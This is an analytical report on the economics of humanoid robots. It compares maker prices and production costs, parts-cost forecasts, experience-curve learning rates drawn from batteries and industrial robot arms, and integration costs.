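Unitree's four-legged robots are better evidence that it can cut costs. Their average production cost fell by 39% between 2023 and 2025, from about ¥21,500 to ¥13,100, while annual sales rose more than sevenfold. But here too the mix of models changed, as the cheap consumer Go2 took a larger share in 2024.

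Unitree's average humanoid price fell by 47% a year over the two years, while its production cost fell by about 8% a year. Hourly cost projections depend heavily on which trend continues. The price can't keep falling at 47% a year, because that decline depended on a profit margin that is now much smaller. If Unitree gave up its entire gross profit, the 2025 average price would drop to $9,100 and go no lower until production became cheaper.

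Prices are still some way above that floor, and they have probably fallen further in 2026. Unitree shipped about 5,900 humanoids in the first half of the year, according to TechNode, and Huxiu puts its total revenue for the period at ¥1.152 billion. The average price could have stayed at ¥166,400 only if humanoids provided at least 80% of that revenue, up from about half in 2025. If their share did not change, the average was around ¥100,000, or $15,000. Smaller models may again explain the drop. The R1 Air starts at ¥29,900, or about $4,400, compared with ¥85,000 for a basic G1.

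These prices are not below cost. Unitree made an adjusted net profit of ¥591 million in 2025, about 35% of its revenue, after paying for research and sales. But UBTECH lost ¥339 million in the first half of 2026 despite a gross margin of 44.7% across its products, so its prices do not yet cover development and overheads.

### Where the money goes in the parts

Roland Berger's forecast for 2035 breaks down the cost of parts by subsystem for two types of humanoid. The advanced robot is full-sized and meant for complex industrial work, while the entry-level one is 120 to 140 centimetres tall and handles simple tasks. Actuators, the units that move the joints, are the largest cost in both. Each actuator combines a motor with a gear or screw, sensors and drive electronics.

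| Parts | Advanced robot, 2035 | Entry-level robot, 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators for the body | $4,000 | $1,265 |
| Hands | $1,400 | $333 |
| Structure, computing, sensors, batteries and other motion parts | About $5,130 | About $2,050 |
| Connectors, wiring and the rest | $440 | $230 |
| Total, rounded | $11,000 | $3,900 |

A humanoid has 25 to 35 actuators, according to the study, so $4,000 for a full set is only $115 to $160 each. Roland Berger estimates that critical subsystems such as actuators must become 50% to 90% cheaper before humanoids are ready for commercial use. If $4,000 is the cost after that reduction, a set of actuators costs between $8,000 and $40,000 today.

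The forecast also depends on a large increase in production. Roland Berger's market totals imply that the industry will make about 10 million humanoids a year by 2035 in its baseline scenario and 30 million in its optimistic one. TechNode reports a projection of 60,000 for 2026, so even the baseline requires annual output to grow more than 150-fold.

Whether $11,000 is plausible depends on which of today's robots is the starting point. William Blair's analysts estimate that parts for a Western humanoid cost roughly $100,000 in 2026. That cost would have to fall about 22% a year to reach $11,000 in 2035. Bank of America's estimate for a Chinese-made robot was $35,000 in 2025, which would have to fall 11% a year to reach the same figure.

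The parts in Unitree's average humanoid cost even less, between $7,400 and $9,100 in 2025. This range is based on the company's accounts, which report that materials make up 82% of production costs across its products and a higher share for humanoids. Unitree would need to cut this cost by only 6% to 8% a year to reach Roland Berger's 2035 forecast of $3,900 for an entry-level robot. The forecast therefore looks conservative for small humanoids, although Unitree's average also includes some larger models.

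Even the five full-size H1s that Unitree sold in 2023 cost $10,900 each to produce, about what Roland Berger expects the parts of an advanced robot to cost in 2035. One reason is that Unitree's humanoids share components with its four-legged robots, of which it sold more than 33,000 between 2023 and 2025, so it was buying and making many of the parts in large numbers before it had sold many humanoids. It also designs its own motors, gears and laser scanners, so it does not pay another company's profit on a finished actuator.

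The comparison is too favorable to the H1, though, because production cost excludes development and Unitree sells dexterous hands separately. The H1 was also a platform for research and demonstrations, whereas Roland Berger's advanced robot is meant to do a job.

### What a factory robot needs

The basic G1 costs about $12,600 in China and around $16,000 abroad. Using that price in the hourly formula would give a very low figure, but the G1 was not built for factory shifts.

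The simplest difference between entry-level and advanced robots is how much they can lift. To hold a 10-kilogram box half a metre in front of its shoulders, a robot needs about 49 newton-metres of turning force at the shoulders, before counting the weight of its own arms. Stronger arms need larger motors and gears, which make the robot heavier, so the hips, knees and ankles need stronger actuators too. In Roland Berger's forecast, the advanced robot weighs about twice as much as the entry-level one, and its actuators cost more than three times as much.

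Hands add to the gap, since the advanced robot's hands cost four times as much. Roland Berger considers today's hands not robust enough for continuous industrial use. A hand with a human-like sense of touch would need more than 100 sensors, all able to survive repeated knocks. A robot that only moves plastic totes can manage with simple grippers, but loses some of the versatility that is the reason to buy a humanoid.

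Safety equipment is harder to price because the rules do not exist yet. When a robot arm bolted to the floor detects a person too close, its controller can cut the power. A two-legged robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person, so it needs sensors that cover its whole surroundings and a controller that can stop it while keeping it balanced. UBTECH is developing all-round obstacle detection with automatic emergency braking for its humanoids. Roland Berger says existing safety standards do not apply to humanoids and expects new ones to take at least two to three years, so any robot bought now may need changes later or have to work in a fenced-off area.

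A factory robot also has to work through a whole shift. Unitree acknowledges in its prospectus that long, intensive work on a single task requires a design that gives more priority to battery life, cooling and low weight, and that it lacks the staff and money to develop such specialised versions for many industries at once. UBTECH has gone further with its fourth-generation industrial humanoid. The robot's batteries take two minutes to replace, and lighter materials have cut its weight by more than 15%. But aerospace-grade materials are expensive. PEEK, a strong plastic that Roland Berger lists among the structural materials for humanoids, costs five to ten times as much as ordinary industrial plastic.

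A factory humanoid doesn't necessarily have to cost $95,000. If UBTECH earned its overall gross margin of 44.7% on humanoids, each one would cost it about $53,000 to supply, including the services. The true figure is probably lower, since KrASIA links the company's improved profitability to the growing share of humanoids in its sales. But until a maker sells a robot equipped for shift work at Unitree's prices, UBTECH's average is the better guide to what an industrial customer pays in China, and it is close to the $90,000 in Minevich's example.

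### Chinese and Western costs

Unitree's starting prices are $4,400 and $12,600, while similar robots from outside China are priced at $30,000 to more than $130,000, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. List prices exaggerate the gap, since Unitree's customers paid $24,700 on average. The gap in estimated production costs is also smaller. Western robots cost an estimated $90,000 to $100,000 to make, around 2.7 times the $35,000 that Bank of America estimates for the parts of a Chinese robot.

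Volume is part of the explanation, because a company that buys actuators for 150 robots pays far more per actuator than one that buys or makes them for thousands. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, TechNode reports, which leaves fewer than 600 for all other countries combined. Shanghai's AgiBot alone shipped about 8,400. In 2025 the American makers Figure and Agility shipped around 150 robots each, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*.

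A Western maker could narrow the gap by buying Chinese parts, and many do. But US rules known as ICTS restrict information and communications technology from countries the government considers adversaries. Roland Berger reports that Chinese suppliers face exclusion for 13 critical components of a humanoid, and that these rules and export controls force makers to pay two to three times as much for critical parts. If that premium applied to half the parts in the advanced robot of 2035, the total would rise from $11,000 to between $16,500 and $22,000.

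Customers outside China can still buy complete Chinese robots. Foreign sales, including those of four-legged robots, made up 44% of Unitree's main revenue in 2025. But the company warned investors that a change in American tariffs could seriously harm those sales, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026).

Such barriers would most weaken the economic case for humanoids where labour is expensive, as in an American warehouse at $36 an hour, because a robot saves the most there. If American buyers have to choose robots made without Chinese parts, they will pay the higher Western price. Chinese factories can buy the cheaper robots, but they would save less on each worker replaced because their labour costs are lower. A forecast that combines a Chinese robot's price with an American worker's wage therefore depends on trade between the two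 countries staying open.

### Prices charged and prices promised

Tesla's figure of $20,000 to $30,000 for Optimus, which forecasters often use as an input, is still a target. Tesla had not put Optimus on public sale by March 2026, according to Gasgoo. Unitree's draft prospectus from that month, in the English translation published by saranormous (2026), describes the robot as used mainly for Tesla's own development and testing. Musk has tied a cost below $20,000 to production of a million robots a year, which is over 50 times the number that all makers together shipped in the first half of 2026.

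The laptop-level price that Figure's chief executive expects is also only a forecast. 1X charges households a subscription for its NEO robot, but that price is weak evidence of what a robot for industrial shifts costs.

The table calculates hourly cost by dividing each robot's price by 10,000 hours, or five years of single shifts. These figures exclude interest, repairs and supervision. For NEO, the hourly cost is a year's fees divided by 2,000 hours.

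| Robot | Price | Type of figure | Hardware cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 Air | $4,400 | Starting list price in China | $0.44 |
| Unitree G1 | $12,600 | Starting list price in China | $1.26 |
| Unitree, all humanoids, 2025 | $24,700 | Average revenue per robot | $2.47 |
| UBTECH, full-size, first half of 2026 | $95,000 | Average revenue per robot, with services | $9.50 |
| Agility Digit | About $200,000 | Purchase price offered | $20 |
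| 1X NEO | $499 a month | Subscription price | $3 |
| Tesla Optimus | $20,000–30,000 | Target | $2–3 |

Some robots already on sale therefore have hardware costs of $2 to $3 an hour, the level many of the forecasts depend on, but these are mostly research platforms and a home robot. Hardware from the two makers in the table that concentrate on industrial work costs $9.50 to $20 an hour on a single shift.

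## Experience curves and the fall in battery prices

Forecasters who expect cheap humanoids usually assume that robots will become far cheaper as factories make more of them, as batteries and solar panels did. Economists describe this pattern with an experience curve, in which the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, reported the pattern for aircraft in 1936.

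### How the curve works

The formula is short:

cost of unit number X = cost of the first unit × X^(−b)

X is the number of units built so far, and b determines how steeply the cost falls. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). Planners use these equations even for industries that do not exist yet. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for instance, applies them to the magnets and lasers of fusion plants.

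Suppose the first robot of a new type costs $100,000 and the learning rate is 20%, which makes b about 0.32. The second robot costs $80,000, the fourth $64,000 and the 1,000th about $10,800. The next 20% fall, to about $8,700, takes another 1,000 robots. After a million robots, a 20% fall takes another million. Costs therefore fall faster in a young industry, where one year's production can double the total ever made, than in an old one.

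We can also calculate the learning rate from a known fall in cost. If the cost falls from C₁ to C₂ while cumulative production doubles n times, the learning rate is 1 − (C₂/C₁)^(1/n).

### Why costs fall, and why the cause is hard to prove

As a factory makes more of something, its workers and engineers find quicker methods and scrap fewer units. Larger plants spread the cost of buildings and tooling over more output. Sales also pay for research, which can replace an expensive part or process. The basic curve attributes all of these savings to cumulative production. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) warns that the resulting learning rate can be too high or too low if research budgets and production grow at different speeds.

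A bigger complication is that costs may fall over time for reasons unrelated to production. Suppose that cumulative production grows 40% a year and that, for unrelated reasons, cost falls 10% a year. Production then doubles about every two years, and in two years the cost falls by about 20%. A plot of cost against cumulative production would show a learning rate of about 20%, even though production caused none of the fall. The innovation researcher Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern in real data, with cumulative production growing roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 technologies studied. Falling costs can also increase production, because a product that gets cheaper sells more.

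Data from the Second World War partly avoid this problem, because governments bought military equipment out of need, regardless of how its cost was changing. Using a large set of wartime production data, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, concluded that production experience and progress unrelated to it contributed roughly equally to lower costs. If humanoid costs followed the same pattern, about half of the expected fall would come with time even if orders were lower than expected. That estimate may be too optimistic, because a robot maker with few orders also has less money for research.

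### How well the curves forecast

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on their 62 technologies, which ranged from transistors to beer. They fitted each formula to the data available up to a given past year and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's formula forecast most accurately. A formula that used only time came close behind, as Sahal's argument would suggest. One that combined time with cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison.

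Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. The square root of the error, measured in logarithms, rose by about 0.025 a year. In the same paper, Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to project that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The projection was therefore uncertain by a factor of two at 11 years and about five at 21 years.

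Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out why the errors grow. They made forecasts for 51 technologies up to 20 years ahead, using only six years of data each time, and found that the errors were consistent with this approximate formula:

variance of the error ≈ 1.37 × σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of year-to-year changes in the data, and σ measures how much the cost fluctuates from one year to the next. The factor of 1.37 is included because one year's shock tends to carry over into the next. The τ term is there because shocks accumulate. A shortage that raises the price this year also raises the starting point for every later year. The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the slope of the curve. A small error has little effect after one year but compounds over twenty, and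 the error is unlikely to be small when there are only a few years of data.

The table uses the formula with σ = 0.145, the value Lafond and colleagues estimated for solar modules. About two thirds of outcomes should fall within the stated factor of the forecast, above or below.

| Years ahead | Error factor with 41 years of data | Error factor with 6 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
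| 10 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 2.5 | About 5 |

Humanoid makers have about three years of usable sales figures. Even with six years of figures, and with prices no more erratic than those of solar modules, RethinkX's projection of ten cents an hour for 2045 would need a range of roughly two to fifty cents. The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows future production exactly, but anyone forecasting robot costs has to guess that too.

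Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from published experience curves, and they acknowledge that this probably makes their sample unrepresentative. People rarely draw an experience curve for a product that failed to get cheaper. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives nuclear power as a counterexample to falling costs. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States doubled or tripled over several decades, while expert forecasts stayed too low by a factor of about three.

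Forecasters made the opposite mistake with solar power. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) compares its projections with about 570 scenarios from the large models that climate researchers use. Around 85% of the scenarios had higher solar costs than the paper's median projection. Many of the models started from an outdated price, and correcting it removed most of the gap. Humanoid forecasts could also start from the wrong cost, since current estimates of parts cost differ almost threefold between Chinese and Western robots.

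### The lithium-ion record

The inflation-adjusted price of lithium-ion cells per unit of stored energy has fallen by about 97% since they went on sale in 1991, according to *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020). Between 1992 and 2016 it fell by an average of 13% a year, or 20% with each doubling of cumulative market size.

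Earlier studies had put the learning rate between 14% and 30%, mainly because they used different price data. Ziegler and Trancik showed that simple extrapolations from the earlier data had cells reaching $75 per kilowatt-hour as early as 2009 or as late as 2027. In 2025 the average battery pack for stationary storage, including both cells and housing, cost about $72 per kilowatt-hour, so cells reached $75 sooner than the slowest extrapolation predicted but many years later than the fastest did.

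BloombergNEF, a research firm, has surveyed the price of complete battery packs since 2010. The average fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in that year to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher, its head of clean transport. That is an average fall of 16% a year. Prices rose in 2022, when lithium and other battery metals became much more expensive, then fell to $139 in 2023 and $115 in 2024 (Energy-Storage.news, *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year*, 2025).

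In December 2025 BloombergNEF forecast that battery prices would fall a further 3%, to $105 per kilowatt-hour in 2026, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). The price instead rose 5%, from $111 (the 2025 price in 2026 dollars) to $117, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). A well-informed forecaster in a mature industry thus underestimated the price by about 8% after inflation, only one year ahead.

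Battery prices rose in 2026 even though factories made more batteries than ever, so lost experience did not cause the rise. Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that demand for grid storage outran supply, and that American tariffs and local production raised pack prices in North America by 16%, to $145, compared with $88 in China. BloombergNEF still expects prices to fall over the next five to ten years, but more gradually than before.

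Raw materials now strongly influence battery prices. *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026) quotes an executive at the Chinese energy company Envision, who said that lithium carbonate had fallen from a peak of about ¥210,000 a tonne to ¥80,000. He expected this alone to cut the cost of a storage system by more than 15%. As manufacturing gets more efficient, materials make up a larger share of the remaining cost, and a swing in the price of one metal can mask a year or more of savings from learning.

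Competition has also lowered battery prices. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the 2025 fall, despite higher metal prices, to surplus factory capacity, intense competition and a shift to a cheaper type of cell. Part of the fall therefore came from lower profit margins, which can rise again. Experience curves usually rely on prices because companies seldom reveal their costs, but a humanoid's price can fall much faster than its cost, as Unitree's accounts have already shown.

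Research and development accounted for more than half of the long decline in lithium-ion battery costs, mostly through better chemistry and materials, according to BEST Magazine's report on *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021). Economies of scale came second. Ziegler told MIT News that research remained the largest contributor for some twenty years after the batteries reached the market. A robot maker that hopes for a battery-like learning rate is therefore counting on a series of technical improvements as well as bigger factories.

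### How far humanoids resemble batteries

Humanoids share some of the features that helped battery prices fall. Each robot contains 25 to 35 actuators, so a factory that makes 10,000 robots needs around 300,000 actuators, and makers can use a few standard sizes throughout the body. The potential market is large, and governments and investors are willing to fund production capacity before there is demand for it. Funding for humanoid companies reached $4.3 billion in 2025, according to *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article on Bank of America's forecasts.

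Some of a humanoid's parts, however, have already been through most of the price decline that comes with experience. Cameras, chips and battery cells come from industries so large that robots barely add to their cumulative production. A humanoid drawing the 500 watts that General Robots estimated would need a 4-kilowatt-hour battery to run for eight hours. At the average pack price, that battery costs less than $500, or a little over 1% of the $35,000 that Bank of America estimates for a Chinese robot's parts. Cheaper batteries made electric cars affordable, but they would hardly change the cost of a humanoid. Actuators matter far more to that cost, and the price histories of motors, gears and industrial robots are a closer guide to their future prices.

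The greatest difference between batteries and humanoids is that battery storage has a constant unit. A kilowatt-hour is the same quantity in 2026 as it was in 1991. Nagy and colleagues included a technology in their database only if its unit stayed the same throughout. "One humanoid" would not qualify, because it can mean anything from a small R1 Air to a full-sized factory robot.

The design is also unsettled. According to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, an experience curve is valid only once a technology has reached the market, and costs may rise before then. Humanoids are on sale, but the version for factory shifts is unfinished. It still needs tougher hands and safety systems, which could raise the total parts cost for a few years even as each existing part gets cheaper.

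A changing product can also make progress look slower than it is. When Ziegler and Trancik counted energy density as well as storage capacity, their estimated learning rate for lithium-ion cells rose from 20% to 27%, because the batteries had also become lighter and smaller for the price. An experience curve for robot prices would likewise leave out any gain in working speed.

Wind power is a warning that a machine can get cheaper without a fall in the other costs of deploying it. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of renewable electricity into its components. In solar power, the panels and the rest of the installation have both become about 12% cheaper each year since 1990. Wind turbines have become 4% cheaper each year, but the remaining cost of building a wind farm, including installation and permits, has not fallen. The two researchers therefore expect the cost of wind power to level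 off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar reaches about $8 in 2050. They say the costs diverged because panels stayed much the same size and installers standardised the work, whereas turbines kept growing and became harder to put up.

A humanoid that needs months of engineering at each new site has a cost structure closer to wind's. The $90,000 robot from Minevich's example, at $9 an hour for hardware and $3 for everything else, costs $12 an hour in total. If the hardware became 13% cheaper every year, as battery cells did, it would cost about $2.25 an hour after ten years. If the other costs stayed at $3, the total would be $5.25, a fall of 56%, compared with 75% for the hardware alone. The total couldn't fall below $3 unless the other costs fell too.

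### What Bank of America's forecast assumes

Bank of America expects the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to less than $17,000 in 2030. It expects yearly shipments to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. Together, these separate forecasts imply a learning rate.

If shipments grow by the same percentage every year, makers will ship about 2.4 million robots from 2026 to 2030. Assume that they had built about 20,000 by the end of 2025. Cumulative production then rises roughly 122-fold, which is 6.9 doublings:

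learning rate = 1 − (17,000 / 35,000)^(1/6.9) ≈ 10%

The result doesn't depend much on the starting number, which nobody knows exactly. With 10,000 robots built by the end of 2025, the rate is about 9%, and with 40,000 it is about 11%.

Ten per cent is a modest rate, half that for lithium-ion cells. Estimates by Lafond and colleagues imply about 23% for solar modules and 38% for memory chips. They also imply 11% for polystyrene and only 5% for wind turbines, so not every manufactured product reaches 10%.

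Unitree's accounts allow a rough check of how fast the cost of humanoids falls with experience. Its cumulative humanoid sales rose from 417 at the end of 2024 to 5,632 a year later, or 3.8 doublings, while its average production cost fell from $11,900 to $9,100. The cost therefore fell about 7% per doubling. The same calculation with Unitree's prices gives 11%, but a good part of that decline came from a shrinking margin. Two years of data from one company, with a changing mix of models, are too little to establish the rate. The rate for individual parts may be higher, because cumulative production of the parts shared with Unitree's four-legged robots doubled fewer times.

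The volumes are the more ambitious part of the forecast. Makers shipped about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, so reaching 90,000 for the year would take almost four times as many in the second half. TechNode's report gives a projection of 60,000. The next table shows the parts cost in 2030 under four shipment assumptions and three learning rates. The calculations start from $35,000 and 20,000 robots, and the results are rounded to the nearest $500. The last column gives the learning rate needed to bring the cost down to $17,000.

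| Shipments | Doublings by end of 2030 | Cost at 5% | Cost at 10% | Cost at 20% | Rate needed for $17,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America's forecast | 6.9 | $24,500 | $17,000 | $7,500 | 10% |
| 60,000 in 2026, then growth of 91% a year, as in the bank's forecast | 6.4 | $25,500 | $18,000 | $8,500 | 11% |
| 60,000 in 2026, then growth of 40% a year | 5.1 | $27,000 | $20,500 | $11,500 | 13% |
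| 60,000 every year | 4.0 | $28,500 | $23,000 | $14,500 | 17% |

The projected cost of a robot's parts depends more on the learning rate than on sales. If shipments never rose above 60,000 a year, the industry would build only an eighth as many robots by 2030 as Bank of America predicts, but at a 10% learning rate the parts would still fall to $23,000, compared with $17,000 at the bank's volumes. The industry has built so few robots that even flat sales would double the total number built four times. At the bank's volumes, the parts would cost $24,500 with a 5% learning rate and $7,500 with a 20% rate.

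The bank's $17,000 is therefore a reasonable central estimate for this kind of robot. A five-year forecast from six years of data has an error factor of 1.7, which gives a range of about $10,000 to $29,000. The range should be somewhat wider here because sales are uncertain and the record is even shorter than six years.

The $9,500 difference in parts cost between a 10% and a 20% learning rate comes to 95 cents an hour over 10,000 hours, or five years of single shifts. If parts stay at 37% to 55% of the selling price, as in Roland Berger's projection, the buyer would pay $1.70 to $2.60 an hour more for the robot at the 10% rate. That is small compared with the $36 an hour that American warehouse labour costs, but it is more than the whole hourly cost in RethinkX's forecast for 2035.

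Doublings of cumulative production become much harder to achieve after 2030. RethinkX expects the cost of robot labour to fall tenfold between 2035 and 2045, from $1 an hour to ten cents. At the 20% learning rate of lithium-ion cells, a tenfold fall requires 10.3 doublings, or nearly 1,300 times as many robots. If shipments grew steadily from Bank of America's 1.2 million in 2030 to the 10 million that Roland Berger's baseline implies for 2035, the industry would have built about 28 million humanoids by then and would need to have built roughly 35 billion by 2045. Even Bank of America's optimistic long-range forecast puts only 3 billion humanoids in existence in 2060. Longer-lasting robots could account for part of the tenfold fall without any change in price, but a battery-like experience curve could not account for all of it by 2045.

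## Price history of industrial robots, motors and gears

Industrial robot arms contain the same kinds of motors, gears, bearings and sensors as a humanoid's joints, and factories have bought the arms since the late 1960s. Their price history is therefore the closest precedent for humanoid hardware.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, collects sales figures from nearly all makers. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2021) compiles average prices from IFR records. Each average is the total value of the robots sold in a country divided by the number sold, in dollars not adjusted for inflation.

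| Average price of an industrial robot | 1990 | 2000 | 2005 | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | $112,100 | $78,600 | $60,000 | $62,000 | $52,800 |
| Germany | $99,200 | $49,500 | $63,400 | $71,300 | $49,700 |
| South Korea | No data | $27,700 | $27,200 | $19,400 | $21,700 |
| China | No data | No data | No data | $51,200 | $32,000 |

North American buyers paid 53% less in 2019 than in 1990, a fall of about 2.6% a year. Prices in Germany halved over the same period, but all of that fall came before 2000. Exchange rates explain some of the swings in German prices, because makers there sell in euros. Even so, UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005), a United Nations press release on the IFR's survey, reported that nominal prices had stopped falling after 2000. It attributed this to the spread of robots to customers outside the car industry,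 who wanted machines adapted to particular jobs.

More recent worldwide figures show a steeper fall. The IFR's *World Robotics 2013* (2013) reports 2012 sales of 159,346 robots worth $8.7 billion, or about $54,600 each. The IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the latest market value at $16.7 billion. Dividing that by the 542,076 robots that factories installed in 2024, as reported in the IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), gives about $30,800 each, 44% less than in 2012.

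Part of that fall reflects a change in who buys robots and which ones they choose. China took about 14% of the robots counted in 2012 and 59% in 2025, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, and Chinese buyers pay much less than North American ones. Small robots have also become a larger part of sales. The world total is an estimate, since the IFR calculates average prices for only five countries and estimates the rest from those, according to its *Sources and methods* (2025). But prices still seem to be falling. The Robot Report cites figures from the research firm Interact Analysis that show revenue fell 5.8% in 2024 and shipments fell 2.4%, which implies a 3.5% drop in the average price.

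### Adjusting for quality

A robot arm sold in 2005 was faster and more accurate than one sold in 1990, so average prices understate how much more a buyer got for the money. Until 2005, the IFR tried to measure this using list prices that five multinational makers each reported for two models. The unadjusted price index fell from 100 in 1990 to 53.5 in 2005. The quality-adjusted index fell to 22.1, which means a robot with 2005 capabilities would have cost about four and a half times as much in 1990.

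Economists have relied heavily on these figures. Graetz and Michaels (2015), in *Robots at Work*, used the survey's prices to argue that cheaper robots drove adoption. SNS's *Robots at work*, a Swedish research brief on their study, reports that prices fell by half before quality adjustment and by four fifths after it. Those falls match the average of the IFR's six national indices at current exchange rates, which stood at 48 and 20 respectively in 2005. Jurkat and colleagues caution that currency movements caused a substantial part of the decline in those indices. The index at fixed exchange rates, which ends at 22.1, avoids this problem.

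The quality adjustment rests on strong assumptions. The IFR gave the control unit a weight of 20% and assumed its price fell as fast as that of American computers. For the mechanical parts, it tracked payload, accuracy, speed and reach, and assumed that the cost of making them would have risen in proportion to any improvement. The index therefore recorded a price cut when accuracy improved, even for factories that had no use for the extra accuracy. An hourly cost for robot work should use the unadjusted price, because that is what the buyer pays, and count extra speed under relative output.

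Prices also fell at different rates for different kinds of work. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) uses Japanese records from 1978 to 2017 that separate robots by application. The price of welding robots fell steadily, while the price of assembly robots fell less. Almost all the welding robots were "playback" machines, which repeat a sequence of movements they have been taught. Adachi and colleagues link the cheaper welding robots to the adoption of numerical control and the replacement of hydraulic actuators with electric motors, both reported in the Japanese press between 1975 and 1985. Humanoids already use electric motors, so they can't get cheaper by replacing hydraulic actuators.

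### A learning rate for robot arms

An experience curve needs cumulative production as well as prices. UNECE put total sales since the 1960s at about 1.5 million robots by the end of 2004, and the IFR put them at 2.47 million by the end of 2012. Other years can be estimated from the number of robots in operation, because outside Japan the IFR assumes that every robot works for exactly 12 years and so counts the sales of the previous 12 years. About 848,000 robots were in operation at the end of 2004, so roughly 650,000 of the 1.5 million were sold before 1993. The 5 million in operation at the end of 2025 bring total sales to about 7.6 million. If the total grew at a constant percentage rate between 2012 and 2025, it would have been 4.5 million in 2019.

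The table combines these totals with the North American prices, which fluctuate less than the German ones.

| Period | Doublings of cumulative sales | North American price | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2004 | 1.2 | $100,000 to $68,000 | 27% |
| 2004–2012 | 0.7 | $68,000 to $62,000 | 12% |
| 2012–2019 | 0.9 | $62,000 to $52,800 | 17% |
| 1992–2019 | 2.8 | $100,000 to $52,800 | 20% |

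The overall learning rate matches the 20% for lithium-ion cells, and it would be higher if it were adjusted for inflation, as the battery figure already is. But it depends heavily on the country and index used. German prices rose 11% between 2004 and 2012, so the learning rate there was negative. Chinese prices between 2012 and 2019 give a rate of 42%. The quality-adjusted index gives 61% for 1992 to 2004, well above the 38% for memory chips, partly because the IFR built the falling price of computers into it. The sales totals also include simple single-purpose machines that Japan counted as robots until 2000. These data can't support an estimate much more precise than 10% to 30%.

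The 20% learning rate is also hard to apply to humanoids because the price record for arms fits a steady fall over time equally well. Cumulative sales of arms doubled fewer than three times in 27 years, while the North American price fell by only 2.3% a year. Which pattern holds matters more for humanoids, because their production is growing much faster. At Bank of America's projected volumes, the parts of a Chinese humanoid would cost about $7,500 in 2030 at the 20% rate and about $31,000 if prices fell by 2.3% a year. The wartime production data suggest a figure between the two.

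### The arm and the installed system

To do any work, a robot arm needs a gripper or tool, equipment that brings parts to it in a fixed position, fencing or sensors to protect people, and an engineer to program it and connect it to the rest of the line. Supplying and setting up all of this is called integration. The IFR's prices exclude it, and Jurkat and colleagues report that the IFR assumes the arm makes up about a third of the cost of the whole system. At the average 2024 arm price of $30,800, the complete system would cost about $92,000.

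It is hard to tell whether integration became cheaper as arms did. The IFR was already using the same ratio in 2013, when it estimated that robot systems were worth three times as much as the robots alone. If the ratio held steady, integration costs fell as fast as arm prices, but it is more likely that the IFR kept using a convenient rule of thumb.

Better evidence comes from the consultancy BCG, which analysed the investment and cost of five common robot set-ups. According to the trade magazine Drives & Controls, BCG found that an advanced spot-welding installation in the United States cost $182,000 on average in 2005 and $133,000 in 2014, a fall of 27%, or 3.4% a year. BCG expected the cost to fall more slowly after that, by 2.3% a year, to $103,000 by 2025.

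The average price of a robot arm in North America fell only slightly, from $60,000 in 2005 to $58,000 in 2014. If welding arms followed the average, nearly all of the $49,000 saving came from integration, and the ratio of system price to arm price fell from 3.0 to 2.3. But welding arms probably fell in price faster than the average, as they did in Japan, so the arm may account for more of the saving. The Robot Report also quotes BCG as describing the same figures as the cost of "owning and operating" the welder, which would include more than installation. The evidence suggests that integration got cheaper, but only by a few per cent a year, much more slowly than batteries did.

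If humanoids needed as much integration as industrial arms, forecasts based on the robot's price would be far too low. In the hourly formula, the $61,600 spent on top of the price of an average arm would add more than $6 an hour over five years of single shifts. That is over twice the hourly hardware cost of a $25,000 humanoid.

### Whether humanoids can avoid integration costs

Humanoid makers can reasonably reply that much of the cost of installing a robot arm goes on changing the workplace to suit it, which a humanoid's shape is meant to make unnecessary. A humanoid can walk to a shelf that people use and pick up a box that arrives at a slightly different angle each time. Roland Berger describes the ability to do varied tasks "without expensive product and facility redesign" as the humanoid's distinctive advantage. Newer control software also learns from examples, which reduces the programming.

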